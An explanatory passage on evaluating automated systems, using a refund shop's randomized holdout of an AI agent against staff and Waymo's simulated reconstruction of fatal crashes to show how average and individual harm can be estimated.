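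The refund shop can run a holdout more easily. Suppose it assigns a random tenth of its customers to checked staff, who make mistakes on 2% of their requests, while the agent's system makes mistakes on 5% of the rest. If mistakes are independent, then with 10,000 requests the estimated difference of three percentage points would typically be off by about half a point. The holdout also gives the shop the lower bound on the baseline's loss that it could not get from a single run.

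Randomly assigning customers to the agent or to staff is better than assigning individual requests, because customers learn from experience. Someone who always deals with staff will behave more like a customer of a shop without an agent. But customers also talk to each other, and a gang may not try to exploit an agent that handles only a tenth of claims. To capture such reactions, a company with shops in many countries could randomly assign whole countries, though it would have far fewer units to compare.

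Even a perfect holdout measures only the average effect. If the error rate is 5% with the system and 2% without it, the system could be harming anywhere from 3% to 5% of customers. The shop can narrow this range by also running the agent on the requests that staff handled in the holdout.

A taxi company can do something similar only in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of a human driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the study included only crashes that human drivers had, it could identify crashes the system would have prevented but not crashes it would have added.
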